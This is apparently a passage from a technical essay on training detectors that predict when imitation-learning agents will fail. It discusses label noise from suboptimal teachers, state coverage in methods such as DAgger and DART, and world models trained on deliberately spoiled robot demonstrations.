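Two labels per observation are not enough to determine the base rate. The suboptimal teacher's rates are 0.6 for 90 per cent of observations and 0.9 for the rest. If the rates were instead 0.54 for half the observations and 0.72 for the other half, zero, one and two mismatches would occur exactly as often. The true base rate could therefore be 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and no number of observations would show which.

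With three labels, the two worlds differ, but only slightly. All three labels are mismatches for 26.7 per cent of observations in one world and 26.5 per cent in the other, so telling them apart with any confidence would take more than 10,000 observations. Practical use requires far more data than the theoretical minimum, especially for estimating the base rate.

### What random label errors do

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to train a classifier on noisy labels when error rates depend only on an item's true class. With enough data, the classifier does as well as one trained on clean labels. The only other condition on the errors is that r + s must be less than 1, where r is the probability that a safe observation gets a mismatch label and s is the probability that a blind spot gets a match label.

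If an observation has probability η of being a blind spot, the probability that its label is a mismatch is

(1 − r − s)·η + r.

In the example, r = 0.6 and s = 0.1, so this is 0.3η + 0.6. An observation that is certain to be safe scores 0.6, and one that is certain to be a blind spot scores 0.9. A higher η always gives a higher score, so the ranking is preserved, but the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag everything. The right threshold is (1 + r − s)/2, or 0.75.

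Natarajan and colleagues also give a correction that works during training. Let ℓ(t, y) be the penalty for predicting t when the label is y, and let −y be the other label. They replace the penalty with

[(1 − e(−y))·ℓ(t, y) − e(y)·ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − r − s),

where e(y) is the error rate for items whose true class is y. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the classifier predicts "blind spot". The corrected penalty is then −1/3 if the label is a mismatch and 3 if it is a match. For a safe observation, the average is 0.6 × (−1/3) + 0.4 × 3 = 1, and for a blind spot it is 0.9 × (−1/3) + 0.1 × 3 = 0. These are the penalties that true labels would have given. The correction requires the error rates, which Natarajan and colleagues treat as known in their proofs and tune on held-out data in their experiments. On one artificial dataset, their classifiers were more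 than 88 per cent accurate with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

Noise of this kind also affects how good a detector appears to be. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived what happens to the AUROC when the test labels are noisy. If a is the share of safe observations among those labelled as blind spots, and b the share of blind spots among those labelled as safe, then

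measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2.

With single labels from the suboptimal teacher, a is 0.86 and b is 0.03, so a detector that ranks perfectly would have a measured AUROC of 0.56. Noise pulls the measured AUROC towards 0.5 but never changes which of two detectors has the higher AUROC, so comparing AUROCs on noisy labels can still identify the best detector. The F1-score lacks this property because its best threshold depends on the noise. This fits the Catcher experiment, where the suboptimal teacher's detector ranked observations very well but had a badly placed threshold.

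Label noise still makes learning harder. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys guarantees for the simplest case, where every label flips with the same probability f. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f)², so flipping 30 per cent of labels multiplies it by about 6, and flipping 40 per cent by 25.

Random flips would not have helped the optimal teacher either. If 30 per cent of its labels in the worked example flipped at random, the three mismatch rates would change from 0, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.3, 0.42 and 0.5. The gap between the two safe groups would shrink, but the gaps between them and the blind spots would shrink by the same factor. The suboptimal teacher closes the gap between the safe groups and leaves one between them and the blind spots. It helped by making the label pattern uniform across safe observations, and the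 extra noise was a drawback that came with that uniformity.

One result in the blind-spot study seems to contradict this. When the optimal teacher labelled randomly chosen situations under the lenient cutoff, removing the false mismatches lowered the F1-score from 0.833 to 0.700 on unseen observations but hardly changed it on seen ones. The false labels may have made the detector more cautious, as they did in Flappy Bird, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the ranking.

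### When error rates vary within a class

The optimal teacher's labels belong to a harder category that Diochnos calls constant-partition noise, where a fixed number of regions each have their own error rate. More generally, the error rate can differ from one example to the next. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors are more likely to mislabel than a sharp one. It requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every example, not just on average.

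Even under that condition, label noise can change the ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that AUROC on noisy labels remains a reliable guide if errors are, roughly, most common where the true class is most uncertain. Without some such pattern, the order can be wrong. For example, a safe observation with a mismatch rate of 0.6 would rank above a blind spot with a rate of 0.5. Ranking all blind spots above all safe observations requires every safe observation to have a lower mismatch rate than every blind spot. The worked example meets this requirement even with the optimal teacher, which is why the raw counts rank so well there.

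Collecting more labels for the same items doesn't remove errors that depend on the item. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, a 2025 benchmark, corrupted the same data ten times. Class-dependent noise spread evenly over a class, while noise that depended on the item affected the same items repeatedly.

Zhang and Martinez measured the effect in 52,500 judgements by seven language models of whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times. On the balanced part of the test set, ten judgements gave only as much information as one or two independent ones. They then fitted the usual two-class model, and its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. The two-class model also underestimated the total error rate every time.

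Their remedy keeps two classes but gives each item its own error rate, drawn from a distribution around the class average. On the balanced part of the test set, this raised the intervals' coverage from zero to 90 per cent. It generally needs five labels per item instead of three, as adding a third class would.

The closest parallel to Catcher is a study of labels that a language model gave to items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that the model labelled 64.7 per cent of one class of database publications correctly, but its accuracy was 81.0 per cent in one cluster of similar items and 21.6 per cent in another. Their method estimates the labels' reliability in each cluster from how often an item's label matches those of its neighbours. It beat the strongest earlier method in eight of ten comparisons.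 The gains were largest where accuracy varied most between clusters, and there was no gain on a dataset where accuracy was nearly uniform. Correcting the labels with a single averaged matrix instead lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Thapaliya and colleagues acknowledge that only part of the overall gain came from treating clusters separately, but the pattern supports the idea that one error rate per class is sometimes not enough.

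They also tried judging reliability by how mixed the labels in a cluster were, but this misled them. A cluster can have mixed labels because the annotator makes mistakes or because it contains several classes. Labels in a blind spot may likewise disagree because the teacher is inconsistent or because an ambulance is sometimes present.

### Would a third class have helped?

Most of the optimal teacher's disadvantage in the worked example comes from the two-class model, not from the labels. With the correct three rates, the best rule for the optimal teacher flags observations with 10 or more mismatches. It catches 59 of the 100 blind spots and raises 19 false alarms, which lifts precision from 20 per cent to 75 per cent and accuracy from 60 per cent to 94 per cent. The suboptimal teacher still does better, with 86 per cent precision and 87 per cent recall, because the gap between its safe observations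 and blind spots is wider (0.3 instead of 0.2).

A person would still have to decide that there are three classes and which of them are safe, because the algorithm finds groups but doesn't identify what they represent. In the two-class version, the starting values determine which group is which by associating mismatches with blind spots, but a middle group could be either safe or a blind spot.

A third class looks less promising in Catcher itself. By the rough calculation from its rules, blind spots and safe observations on the right half both have a mismatch rate of about 1 − p, so it would have nothing to separate. The problem may be worse, because an optimal teacher moves away from bad fruits. When it is close to a fruit, the fruit is usually good, and its moves match the agent's. Some blind spots could then receive fewer mismatches than safe observations, and the ranking would be wrong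 however many classes the model had. This would help explain why the optimal teacher's AUROC was only 0.6, well below the 0.78 that the two-class mistake alone produces in the example. A three-class fit would be an easy test, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not report one.

The paper's results suggest that the two safe groups are only part of the explanation. The optimal teacher's labels gave much higher F1-scores when they came from random situations than from its own play, even with the false mismatches left in. The left half of the screen produces no mismatches in either case, so both sets of labels contain the same two kinds of safe observation. The difference in scores must therefore come from which situations the teacher labelled.

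## Whether a flawed teacher covers more situations

In Catcher, the optimal teacher moves away from bad fruits, so its demonstrations rarely show the paddle close to one. The agent heads for every fruit and often ends up close to a bad one. A careless teacher might therefore produce a better detector because its demonstrations would have better state coverage, meaning they would include more of the situations the agent reaches.

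The same explanation could apply to any ideal teacher that performs the task itself. This teacher avoids danger, so its demonstrations contain no evidence about the dangerous places the agent will reach, and a detector trained on them must extrapolate to those places.

### How far an error rate carries over

Let d_T(s) be the share of its time that the teacher spends in the real situation s, and d_A(s) the agent's share. Let e(s) be the probability that the detector is wrong about s. The detector's error rate is E_T = Σ_s d_T(s)·e(s) in the teacher's situations and E_A = Σ_s d_A(s)·e(s) in the agent's. The two are related by

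E_A ≤ C · E_T, where C = max_s d_A(s)/d_T(s).

The only step in the proof is to write d_A(s) as d_T(s) times the ratio d_A(s)/d_T(s), which is at most C. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio to bound the errors of an agent that imitates a teacher. The same step works for a detector because it only requires an error rate for each situation.

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a pavement and at every step is either in the middle or at the kerb, where it fails. When the agent is in the middle, it has a 20 per cent chance of veering to the kerb at each step. It has the same chance of steering back once there, so in the long run it spends half its time at the kerb. A perfect teacher never leaves the middle, while an imperfect one slips to the kerb at a fixed rate and stays there for one step each time.

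| Teacher | Time in the middle | Time at the kerb | Largest ratio C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Slips 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 5 |
| Slips 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Slips 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 5 |

A detector that never raises an alarm is right in every situation the perfect teacher encounters, but wrong half the time when the agent drives. With the teacher that slips 10 per cent of the time, a detector that misjudges 2 per cent of the teacher's situations misjudges at most 10 per cent of the agent's. It reaches that limit if all its errors are at the kerb.

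A finite ratio can still be too large to be useful. Suppose the robot reaches a ditch only after three slips in a row. A teacher that slips 10 per cent of the time is in the ditch for one step in a thousand. If the agent spends 20 per cent of its time there, C is 200, and an error rate of 2 per cent on the demonstrations guarantees nothing about deployment. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10 per cent in deployment would require the detector to be wrong about no more than 0.05 per cent of the teacher's situations.

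Spencer and colleagues call a problem "hard" if the agent can't copy the teacher exactly and the ratio is infinite, and place it in the "Goldilocks" regime if the ratio is finite. In the Goldilocks regime, a simulator can show where the agent goes, and training can then give extra weight to situations that the teacher visited too rarely. With the teacher that slips 10 per cent of the time, each label from the kerb would count 5 times and each label from the middle 0.56 times. The perfect teacher provides no labels from the kerb to weight.

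### Compounding errors and DAgger

Researchers first noticed the problem in agents. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case in which a self-driving car drifted towards the edge of the road and could not recover. Its human teacher had stayed in the lane, so the car had no examples of how to get back.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors add up. Suppose an agent picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the teacher encountered. One mistake can take it somewhere the teacher never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

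Spencer and colleagues show that if the ratio C is finite, the extra cost is also at most T·C·u·ε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to later cost. With C = 5 and u = 1, the limit in the example drops from 10 mistakes to 0.5.

A detector that only monitors the agent does not compound its errors in this way, because its mistakes don't change where the agent goes. But once the agent relies on the detector for help, a missed failure lets the agent continue into places where the detector may have no data either.

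Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the agent learns to imitate it.
2. The agent performs the task, and the teacher labels every situation it reaches with the action that the teacher would have taken.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the agent trains again on the whole set.
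4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, the researchers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

The extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T² if the teacher can recover from a single mistake within a few steps.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. More demonstrations from a human player did not help the agent, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. An agent trained with an earlier iterative method still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

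In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck right up against one, a position the program had never been in. With DAgger, which adds training data from the agent's own runs, the agent eventually learned to free itself. The best version let the teacher take some of the actions in the early rounds, and it covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Without that help the average was 2,980, possibly because the agent's own early runs also covered a narrow range of situations, with Mario stuck in the same place in much of the data.

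DAgger collects the situations the agent gets itself into and has a very good teacher label them, so wide coverage does not require a flawed teacher. However, DAgger has to let a poor agent act, which can be dangerous outside a game.

### Adding noise to a good teacher

DART gets some of the same coverage without letting the agent act during data collection. While the teacher performs the task, the computer adds random disturbances to its commands, so the teacher has to keep recovering from small errors. In each round, the teacher gives some demonstrations, the agent trains on them, and the computer measures how far the agent's actions differ from the teacher's. The disturbances in the next round imitate those differences, scaled to a guess of how large the final agent's errors will be. If the agent can choose only among a few actions and disagrees with the teacher in 8 steps out of 100,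 then without scaling the computer would replace the teacher's action 8 per cent of the time.

Laskey and colleagues prove a result similar to the kerb example. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, to measure how much the probability distribution of the agent's routes differs from that of the teacher's. Without noise, D is infinite if the agent ever disagrees with the teacher, because the agent can then take a route that the teacher never would. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes D finite. The total error over T steps can then differ between the two sets of routes by at most T·√(D/2). Their proof assumes only that the error at each step is between 0 and 1, so the same limit would hold for a detector.

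In one experiment, four people taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could grasp a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded 49 per cent of the time after ordinary demonstrations and 79 per cent after demonstrations with noise added. With twice as much noise, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time, perhaps because the disturbances were too large for the people to handle. In a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5 per cent, while the agents that DAgger used to collect data earned 80 per cent less than the teacher.

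Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* why noise matters so much when positions and movements are continuous, as they are for a real robot. In this setting, an agent's error can grow by a constant factor at every step. At a factor of 1.1, the error becomes about 14,000 times larger over 100 steps. If the system is unstable enough, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can prevent this in the worst case.

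Training data need to include small deviations from the teacher's path, especially those that the system would amplify. The usual notion of coverage requires, roughly, only that the data include the situations a good policy would visit. A good teacher's demonstrations do so by definition, so Zhang and colleagues call this coverage "maximal" with expert data, yet insufficient. Adding random noise to the commands produces the needed deviations, because the system amplifies the noise and the agent's errors in the same directions. Their proof assumes smooth dynamics and a teacher that can recover from small disturbances.

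In this method, the robot carries out the noisy action, but the recorded label is the action the teacher intended, so the noise widens coverage without making the labels worse. Some demonstrations contain no noise, because noisy routes drift from the normal one, and an agent that learned only from noisy routes could keep an error that more data would not remove.

The right amount of noise depends on the agent. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach through narrow gaps. Their teacher, a path-planning program, took over when the arm was about to collide or had stalled. Without further work from the teacher, the method uses the agent's predictions to estimate its typical error, shifts the recorded positions by errors of that size, and generates movements that lead back to the teacher's path.

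On a flat version of the task, the arm succeeded 68 per cent of the time after demonstrations alone and 87.3 per cent after five rounds of interventions. Adding calibrated noise raised the final rate to 89.3 per cent and improved success by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the five rounds. The method matched the best fixed noise level without requiring a search for it. The best level fell as the agent improved, from between 8 and 16 typical steps of movement in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth.

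The kerb example shows the same pattern. A teacher that slips half the time is ideal for an agent that spends half its time at the kerb. If the agent improves until it is there only 10 per cent of the time, the ideal teacher also slips 10 per cent of the time, and the teacher that slips half the time now has a ratio of 1.8. A teacher with a fixed flaw can therefore suit an agent but not a later version of that agent.

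All these experiments measured how well the agent performed. None tested whether the same data would help a model to predict its failures.

### Random situations compared with demonstrations

The blind-spot study tested coverage directly on detectors. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues either let an optimal teacher play or placed it in randomly chosen situations. In both cases they obtained labels in two ways, from a direct judgement of the agent's move or from a comparison with the teacher's move. (For demonstrations, the direct judgements came from the review of mismatches.) These are the F1-scores of the resulting detectors:

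| Situations and labels | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, judged | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, compared | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |

The rows with judged labels give the cleanest comparison because those labels contain no false mismatches. The teacher is the same and its judgements are correct, so the difference in scores comes from the situations in which it gave them. Under the strict cutoff, demonstrations lower the F1-score on seen observations from 0.996 to 0.476. Under the lenient cutoff, which leaves fewer blind spots to find, the score drops from 0.825 to 0.084. Switching between judged and compared labels changes the scores much less in most cases.

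Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the drop to the teacher's route, which kept the detector from learning about blind spots the agent would later face. In Catcher, the detector improved when they added labels from the agent's own route to 250 demonstration labels. But the added labels contained no false mismatches, so this result does not isolate the effect of coverage.

Coverage here has to refer to real situations, not observations. The optimal teacher often puts the paddle under good fruits, so its demonstrations include many observations of a fruit directly above the paddle. Counting observations would suggest excellent coverage, even though the demonstrations almost never include a bad fruit in that position.

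Coverage and label patterns are not fully separate explanations. Random placement produces good and bad fruits at every position in their true proportions, which also gives the observations a consistent mix of labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues credit this uniformity for how well their label-merging algorithm handled the random data.

Random placement is rarely possible outside a simulator. For example, nobody can put a real car into randomly chosen dangerous positions to ask a teacher what it should do. The random rows therefore show how much a detector can gain from coverage, but not how to get that coverage safely.

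### More accurate labels, worse deployment

Under the lenient cutoff, reviewing the mismatches made the labels more accurate but made results in deployment worse, in both Catcher and Flappy Bird. Before the review, the Catcher detector raised alarms even when the paddle was far from a bad fruit, because the teacher was moving away and the agent would have moved closer. When an alarm was raised, the agent asked for help and the teacher told it to move away.

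After the review, the detector correctly treated these distant positions as safe. The agent stopped asking and moved towards the fruit. It then reached positions close to bad fruits, where the teacher had never been, so the detector had not learned to raise an alarm there.

The detector had changed the ratio C in the bound. An agent that asks for help at every departure from the teacher's route stays close to that route, so it meets situations like those in the training data. With fewer false alarms, the agent travels further from it, and C can become infinite even though the detector has become more accurate in the places the teacher visited. When that happens, a low error rate on the demonstrations is no evidence of a low error rate in deployment.

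The review did no such harm under the strict cutoff, where there were few false labels to remove. In Catcher, the agent asked for help in the same situations with and without the review. In Flappy Bird, it scored −151 with the review and −198 without it. More accurate labels therefore did harm only where the false labels had been compensating for missing coverage.

### How much ground a suboptimal teacher covers

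None of this shows that the suboptimal teacher in Catcher succeeded because it covered more situations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute its success to the pattern of its labels, and they do not report how many situations either teacher visited.

Their scores mostly favour the label explanation. The large gains were on observations that the teacher had visited, where better sorting of the labels is enough to explain them. If coverage were the main cause, the detector should have improved a lot on observations that the teacher had not visited. On unseen observations the F1-score reached at most 0.396, far below the 0.833 that the optimal teacher's comparisons gave in random situations, although the badly placed threshold may have hidden some improvement.

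A teacher that never makes an unacceptable move can also widen coverage only so far. If driving onto the kerb is unacceptable, this teacher never goes there, and the ratio is infinite, as it is for the perfect teacher. A teacher that slips 10 per cent of the time provides the missing data only because some of its slips are unacceptable moves.

But such a teacher can reach the situations where the agent first goes wrong, because the agent makes only acceptable moves until then. Catcher has three possible moves, so a teacher that picks at random among the acceptable ones makes each of them at least a third of the time. If both start from the same positions, the ratio for a situation in which the agent makes its first mistake after t moves is therefore at most 3^t. The ratio has no such limit with the optimal teacher, because that teacher might never make the harmless but suboptimal moves that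 lead to the situation.

The limit is loose. 3^9 is 19,683, but many routes lead to the same position in Catcher, so the real ratio is probably much smaller. If the paddle starts three columns from a bad fruit, an optimal teacher would be twelve columns away after nine moves on a wide enough screen, while a teacher moving at random would typically be within two or three columns of where it started. Under the lenient cutoff, the suboptimal teacher must therefore have spent more time near bad fruits than the optimal one, though it would still have avoided stepping directly underneath them. Under a stricter cutoff, it would have had less freedom and encountered fewer situations.

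A teacher that wanders also leaves the label-merging algorithm fewer labels per observation than one that keeps to a narrow route. A screen with 20 columns and 20 rows has 8,000 possible observations, so 50,000 labels spread evenly would give about six for each. Having fewer labels per observation could be another reason why the suboptimal teacher did worse with small budgets.

### Studies that have measured coverage

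A teacher's coverage is easy to measure when the situations can be counted. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines coverage as the number of different situation-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from recorded actions and rewards, without further practice. Across 6,750 training runs, one family of methods, which estimates the value of actions, needed high coverage to find a good policy. Plain imitation did well when the recorded behaviour earned high rewards.

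A detector has to judge actions that the teacher might not have taken, as the methods that estimate values do. This is a reason to expect coverage to matter more for a detector than for an agent that only imitates, though the study measured the agents' rewards, not how well a detector works.

Two later studies also found that coverage can outweigh quality. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) trained agents on data from expert policies with different amounts of random noise in their actions. Agents generally did better with wider coverage, even though the recorded actions were worse. The researchers recommend wide coverage particularly around situations the best policy would visit.

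*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied scheduling jobs on machines. One set of heuristic solutions contained about half as many different situation-action pairs as a set of random solutions, but had more examples around each. Coverage mattered more than the quality of the solutions. The researchers think this is partly because every decision in scheduling earns a reward that matches the final goal exactly, and every solution has the same number of steps.

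Of these studies, *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) comes closest to testing detectors. The researchers compared two versions of a robot agent, from the same training run, that succeeded about equally often on a single attempt. The earlier version solved more of the starting positions when given many attempts at each. For each version, they trained a critic, a model that scores possible actions, on the original demonstrations and that version's own attempts. Both critics then ranked the same eight actions in new situations, and the researchers estimated each action's true value by continuing from it 16 times in the simulator.

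The critic with data from the broader agent ranked pairs of actions correctly 53.4 per cent of the time on one task, compared with 52.1 per cent for the other critic. On a second task the figures were 58.9 and 54.7 per cent. Both critics were weak, since chance is 50 per cent, and the advantage was small. The broader coverage also came from the agent's behaviour, not a teacher's, so the result is evidence that varied data helps but does not show that a flawed teacher supplies it.

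Noise injection suggests a way to separate the effects of coverage and label patterns in Catcher, where the suboptimal teacher's random moves determined both where it went and which labels the agent received. In one experiment, the teacher could move at random among the acceptable moves while the agent's move is compared with the optimal one. In a second, the teacher could play optimally while the agent's move is compared with a random acceptable one. The first should give the better detector if the advantage comes mainly from coverage, and the second if it comes mainly from the label pattern. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report neither combination, but they did test random situations with optimal labels, which is close to the first experiment, and the detector did well.

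## Seeing good and bad actions in the same situation

A teacher that moves at random will sometimes do different things in the same situation, so its data can show how the outcome depends on the action. An ideal teacher always does the best thing, so its data may not show this. Suppose a driving teacher always brakes behind a cyclist and nothing ever goes wrong. A model trained on these drives to predict outcomes could learn that braking behind a cyclist is safe, or that being behind a cyclist is safe. Both fit the data perfectly, but a model that learned the second would not raise an alarm if the agent accelerated.

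### One action per situation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this in general. Each training record consists of a situation x, the action a that somebody took there, and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor f(x, a) scores how likely the action is to succeed. Suppose that the data contain only one action for each situation, so that a = π(x) in every record. Now define a second predictor that ignores the action:

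h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

In every record, h(x) = f(x, π(x)) = f(x, a). The two predictors therefore have the same training error, which gives no reason to prefer f to h.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the teacher is. If a careful driver always brakes behind cyclists, or a reckless one always accelerates, the data show only one action in that situation. Only a teacher whose actions vary can provide examples of both.

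Xu, Hu and colleagues point out that a predictor can ignore the action without penalty, but a trained network may not, since it might have learned from other situations that accelerating towards an obstacle ends badly. A predictor that ignores the action can also be a good detector if the agent always does the same thing in a given situation and the data come from its own runs, because the situation alone is then enough to predict whether it will fail. Ignoring the action becomes a problem when the detector has to judge actions that are missing from its data, either because the data came from a teacher or because the agent has changed since.

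For the same reason, the proposition doesn't directly explain the Catcher result. The detector there scored observations, not actions, and each label already compared the agent's move with the teacher's.

Pairs of records with the same situation, different actions and different outcomes remove the ambiguity. A predictor that ignores actions must give both records in a pair the same score u. With the usual logistic loss, the pair costs it

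log(1 + e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u),

which is smallest at u = 0, where the predictor gives each action a 50 per cent chance of success. The loss is then 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that separates the two scores by Δ can get the loss down to 2 log(1 + e^(−Δ/2)). With Δ = 4, which corresponds to success probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, that is 0.25. Training on such pairs therefore rewards a predictor for paying attention to the action.

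### Spoiling successful demonstrations

Xu, Hu and colleagues built a method called CureWM to supply this kind of contrast to world models. A robot world model predicts what will happen if the robot carries out a given sequence of actions, as a video, as a value that estimates success, or both. The released models that they examined often predicted success for actions that had in fact failed. CureWM works as follows:

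1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as when the gripper closes.
2. Keep all the actions before that moment and alter the later ones, for example by gripping too weakly, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. Do this at several levels of severity.
3. Run each altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
4. Train the world model further on these successes and failures, together with its original data.

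There are six kinds of alteration. A kind enters the training data only if its failure rate never drops as the severity goes up.

The main test used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. Xu, Hu and colleagues added 822 altered runs (242 failures and 580 successes) to 2,000 original records. The baseline was the same model trained for equally long on the original records alone. Both models then predicted values for 484 failed and 1,196 successful altered runs that were not among the 822. A value of 0.5 or less counted as an alarm.

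| | Baseline | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Missed failures | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of successes | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Average value of successful actions minus failing ones | 0.003 | 0.282 |

These rates imply that about 21 per cent of the baseline's alarms were correct, compared with 43 per cent for CureWM. Random alarms would have been correct 29 per cent of the time, so the baseline did worse than chance at this threshold.

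The CureWM column shows the best of four training runs. Missed failures in the four runs ranged from 30.2 to 43.0 per cent and averaged 37.9. The improvement also depended on the kind of alteration. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but stayed at about 0.5 when the gripper oscillated on contact. For tilted wrists it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35 to 68 per cent, which accounts for most of the overall increase in false alarms.

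The test failures were of the same six kinds as the training failures. When Xu, Hu and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, the model still missed fewer weak grips and early releases than the released model. For tilted wrists, however, the share of failures missed rose from 58 to 70 per cent in one of two test groups. Familiarity with the demonstrations may have helped too, since only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original data.

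On two other sets of LIBERO tasks, for which the model had seen no altered runs, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.629 and from 0.466 to 0.587. On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, it was 0.493, no better than chance. The model missed only 2.5 per cent of the failures there, but it also raised false alarms on 99.4 per cent of the successes. The threshold may partly explain this. In training, the value of a successful run is discounted by 1 per cent for each remaining step, so it is below 0.5 whenever 69 or more steps remain. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the model was unable to tell successes from failures on these tasks.

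### The physical robot

Xu, Hu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that picks up a cup and moves it. The world model here predicts video. They counted a predicted video as success-like if its final image was closer to a recording of the successful run than to one of the failed run.

After the model adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations, its predictions resembled successes for 65 of 71 failures. The researchers then trained one copy on 31 unaltered successes and another on the same 31 plus 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs. In two tests with 15 new failures each, the first copy's predictions resembled successes for 27 of the 30 failures, and the second's for 10. AUROC was 0.67 for the first copy and 0.90 for the second. Three people also watched predicted videos without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged 8 of 15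 failing runs successful in videos from the model before this training, and none in videos from CureWM.

Nobody could use this score to monitor a robot, because it requires a recording of how the same run ends when it succeeds. The second copy also had 145 training runs, compared with 31 for the first. Its training on cups did not help with picking up cubes, though training on altered cube runs did.

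In one variation of the experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues added only the 24 successful altered runs to the 31 unaltered ones, and the model still made success-like predictions for all 15 failures in the first test. A suboptimal teacher that never makes an unacceptable move supplies only this harmless kind of variation. If every run in the data succeeds, a predictor that always answers "success" fits perfectly, however varied the actions are. A model that learns from outcomes therefore needs some actions that fail. The teacher in Catcher did not need to supply them because its labels did not record outcomes.

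Harmless variations may still help once there are failures to compare them with. On LIBERO-Goal, removing the 580 successful altered runs reduced the gap between the values of successful and failing actions from 0.282 to 0.152. The model missed 43.4 to 49.0 per cent of failures without the harmless variations and 30.2 to 43.0 per cent with them. However, training runs differed so much that the evidence is not strong.

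### The agent's own failures

Altering demonstrations takes some work, and an agent already produces failures when it runs. To compare the two sources, Xu, Hu and colleagues ran the original agent 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and collected 238 failures, more than 60 per cent of them on two of the ten tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful runs and the same amount of training.

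The gap in average value between successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the agent's own failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. Using the agent's own failures did reduce the share of failures missed, from 79.3 per cent to 66.9, but mainly by lowering values for both kinds of action. The average fell from 0.594 to 0.545 for failing actions and almost as much, from 0.597 to 0.559, for successful ones.

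A lack of contrast could explain this. For 69 of the 140 failures, the data included a successful run from the same starting position, but the two runs differed from the first action, so the data don't show which action made the difference. An altered demonstration is identical to the successful run up to the alteration.

Some agents never provide the contrast because they keep making the same mistake. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, had language-model agents control a simulated robot arm in tasks with hidden traps. In one task, the agent has to put cubes into a box with a nearly invisible lid. Four agents made 36 attempts in total and never removed the lid. A detector could learn from these attempts that the task tends to fail, but not that it fails because the lid is still on.

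The comparison between the two sources is not entirely fair, though, because all 484 test failures came from altered demonstrations. A detector in use would face the agent's own failures, and the ranking might reverse on those. Xu, Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent's own failures are ineffective in general.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered recordings of successful runs can't faithfully represent the failures of a robot that keeps reacting to what it has just done. They examined three reward models, which score how well a robot is performing a task. One of them, ReWiND, gets its negative examples from such altered recordings. When judging which of two real runs was better, the models agreed with people 72 to 77 per cent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the time for using tools; chance agreement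 is 50 per cent. Showing another of the models videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, while written descriptions of failures hardly helped.

CureWM partly answers this objection, because the robot carries out the altered actions and the recording shows what happened. But the robot follows a fixed script after the error, so the altered demonstrations would not include reactions a real agent might have, such as chasing a fumbled cup across the table.

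### Failure labels that are mostly wrong

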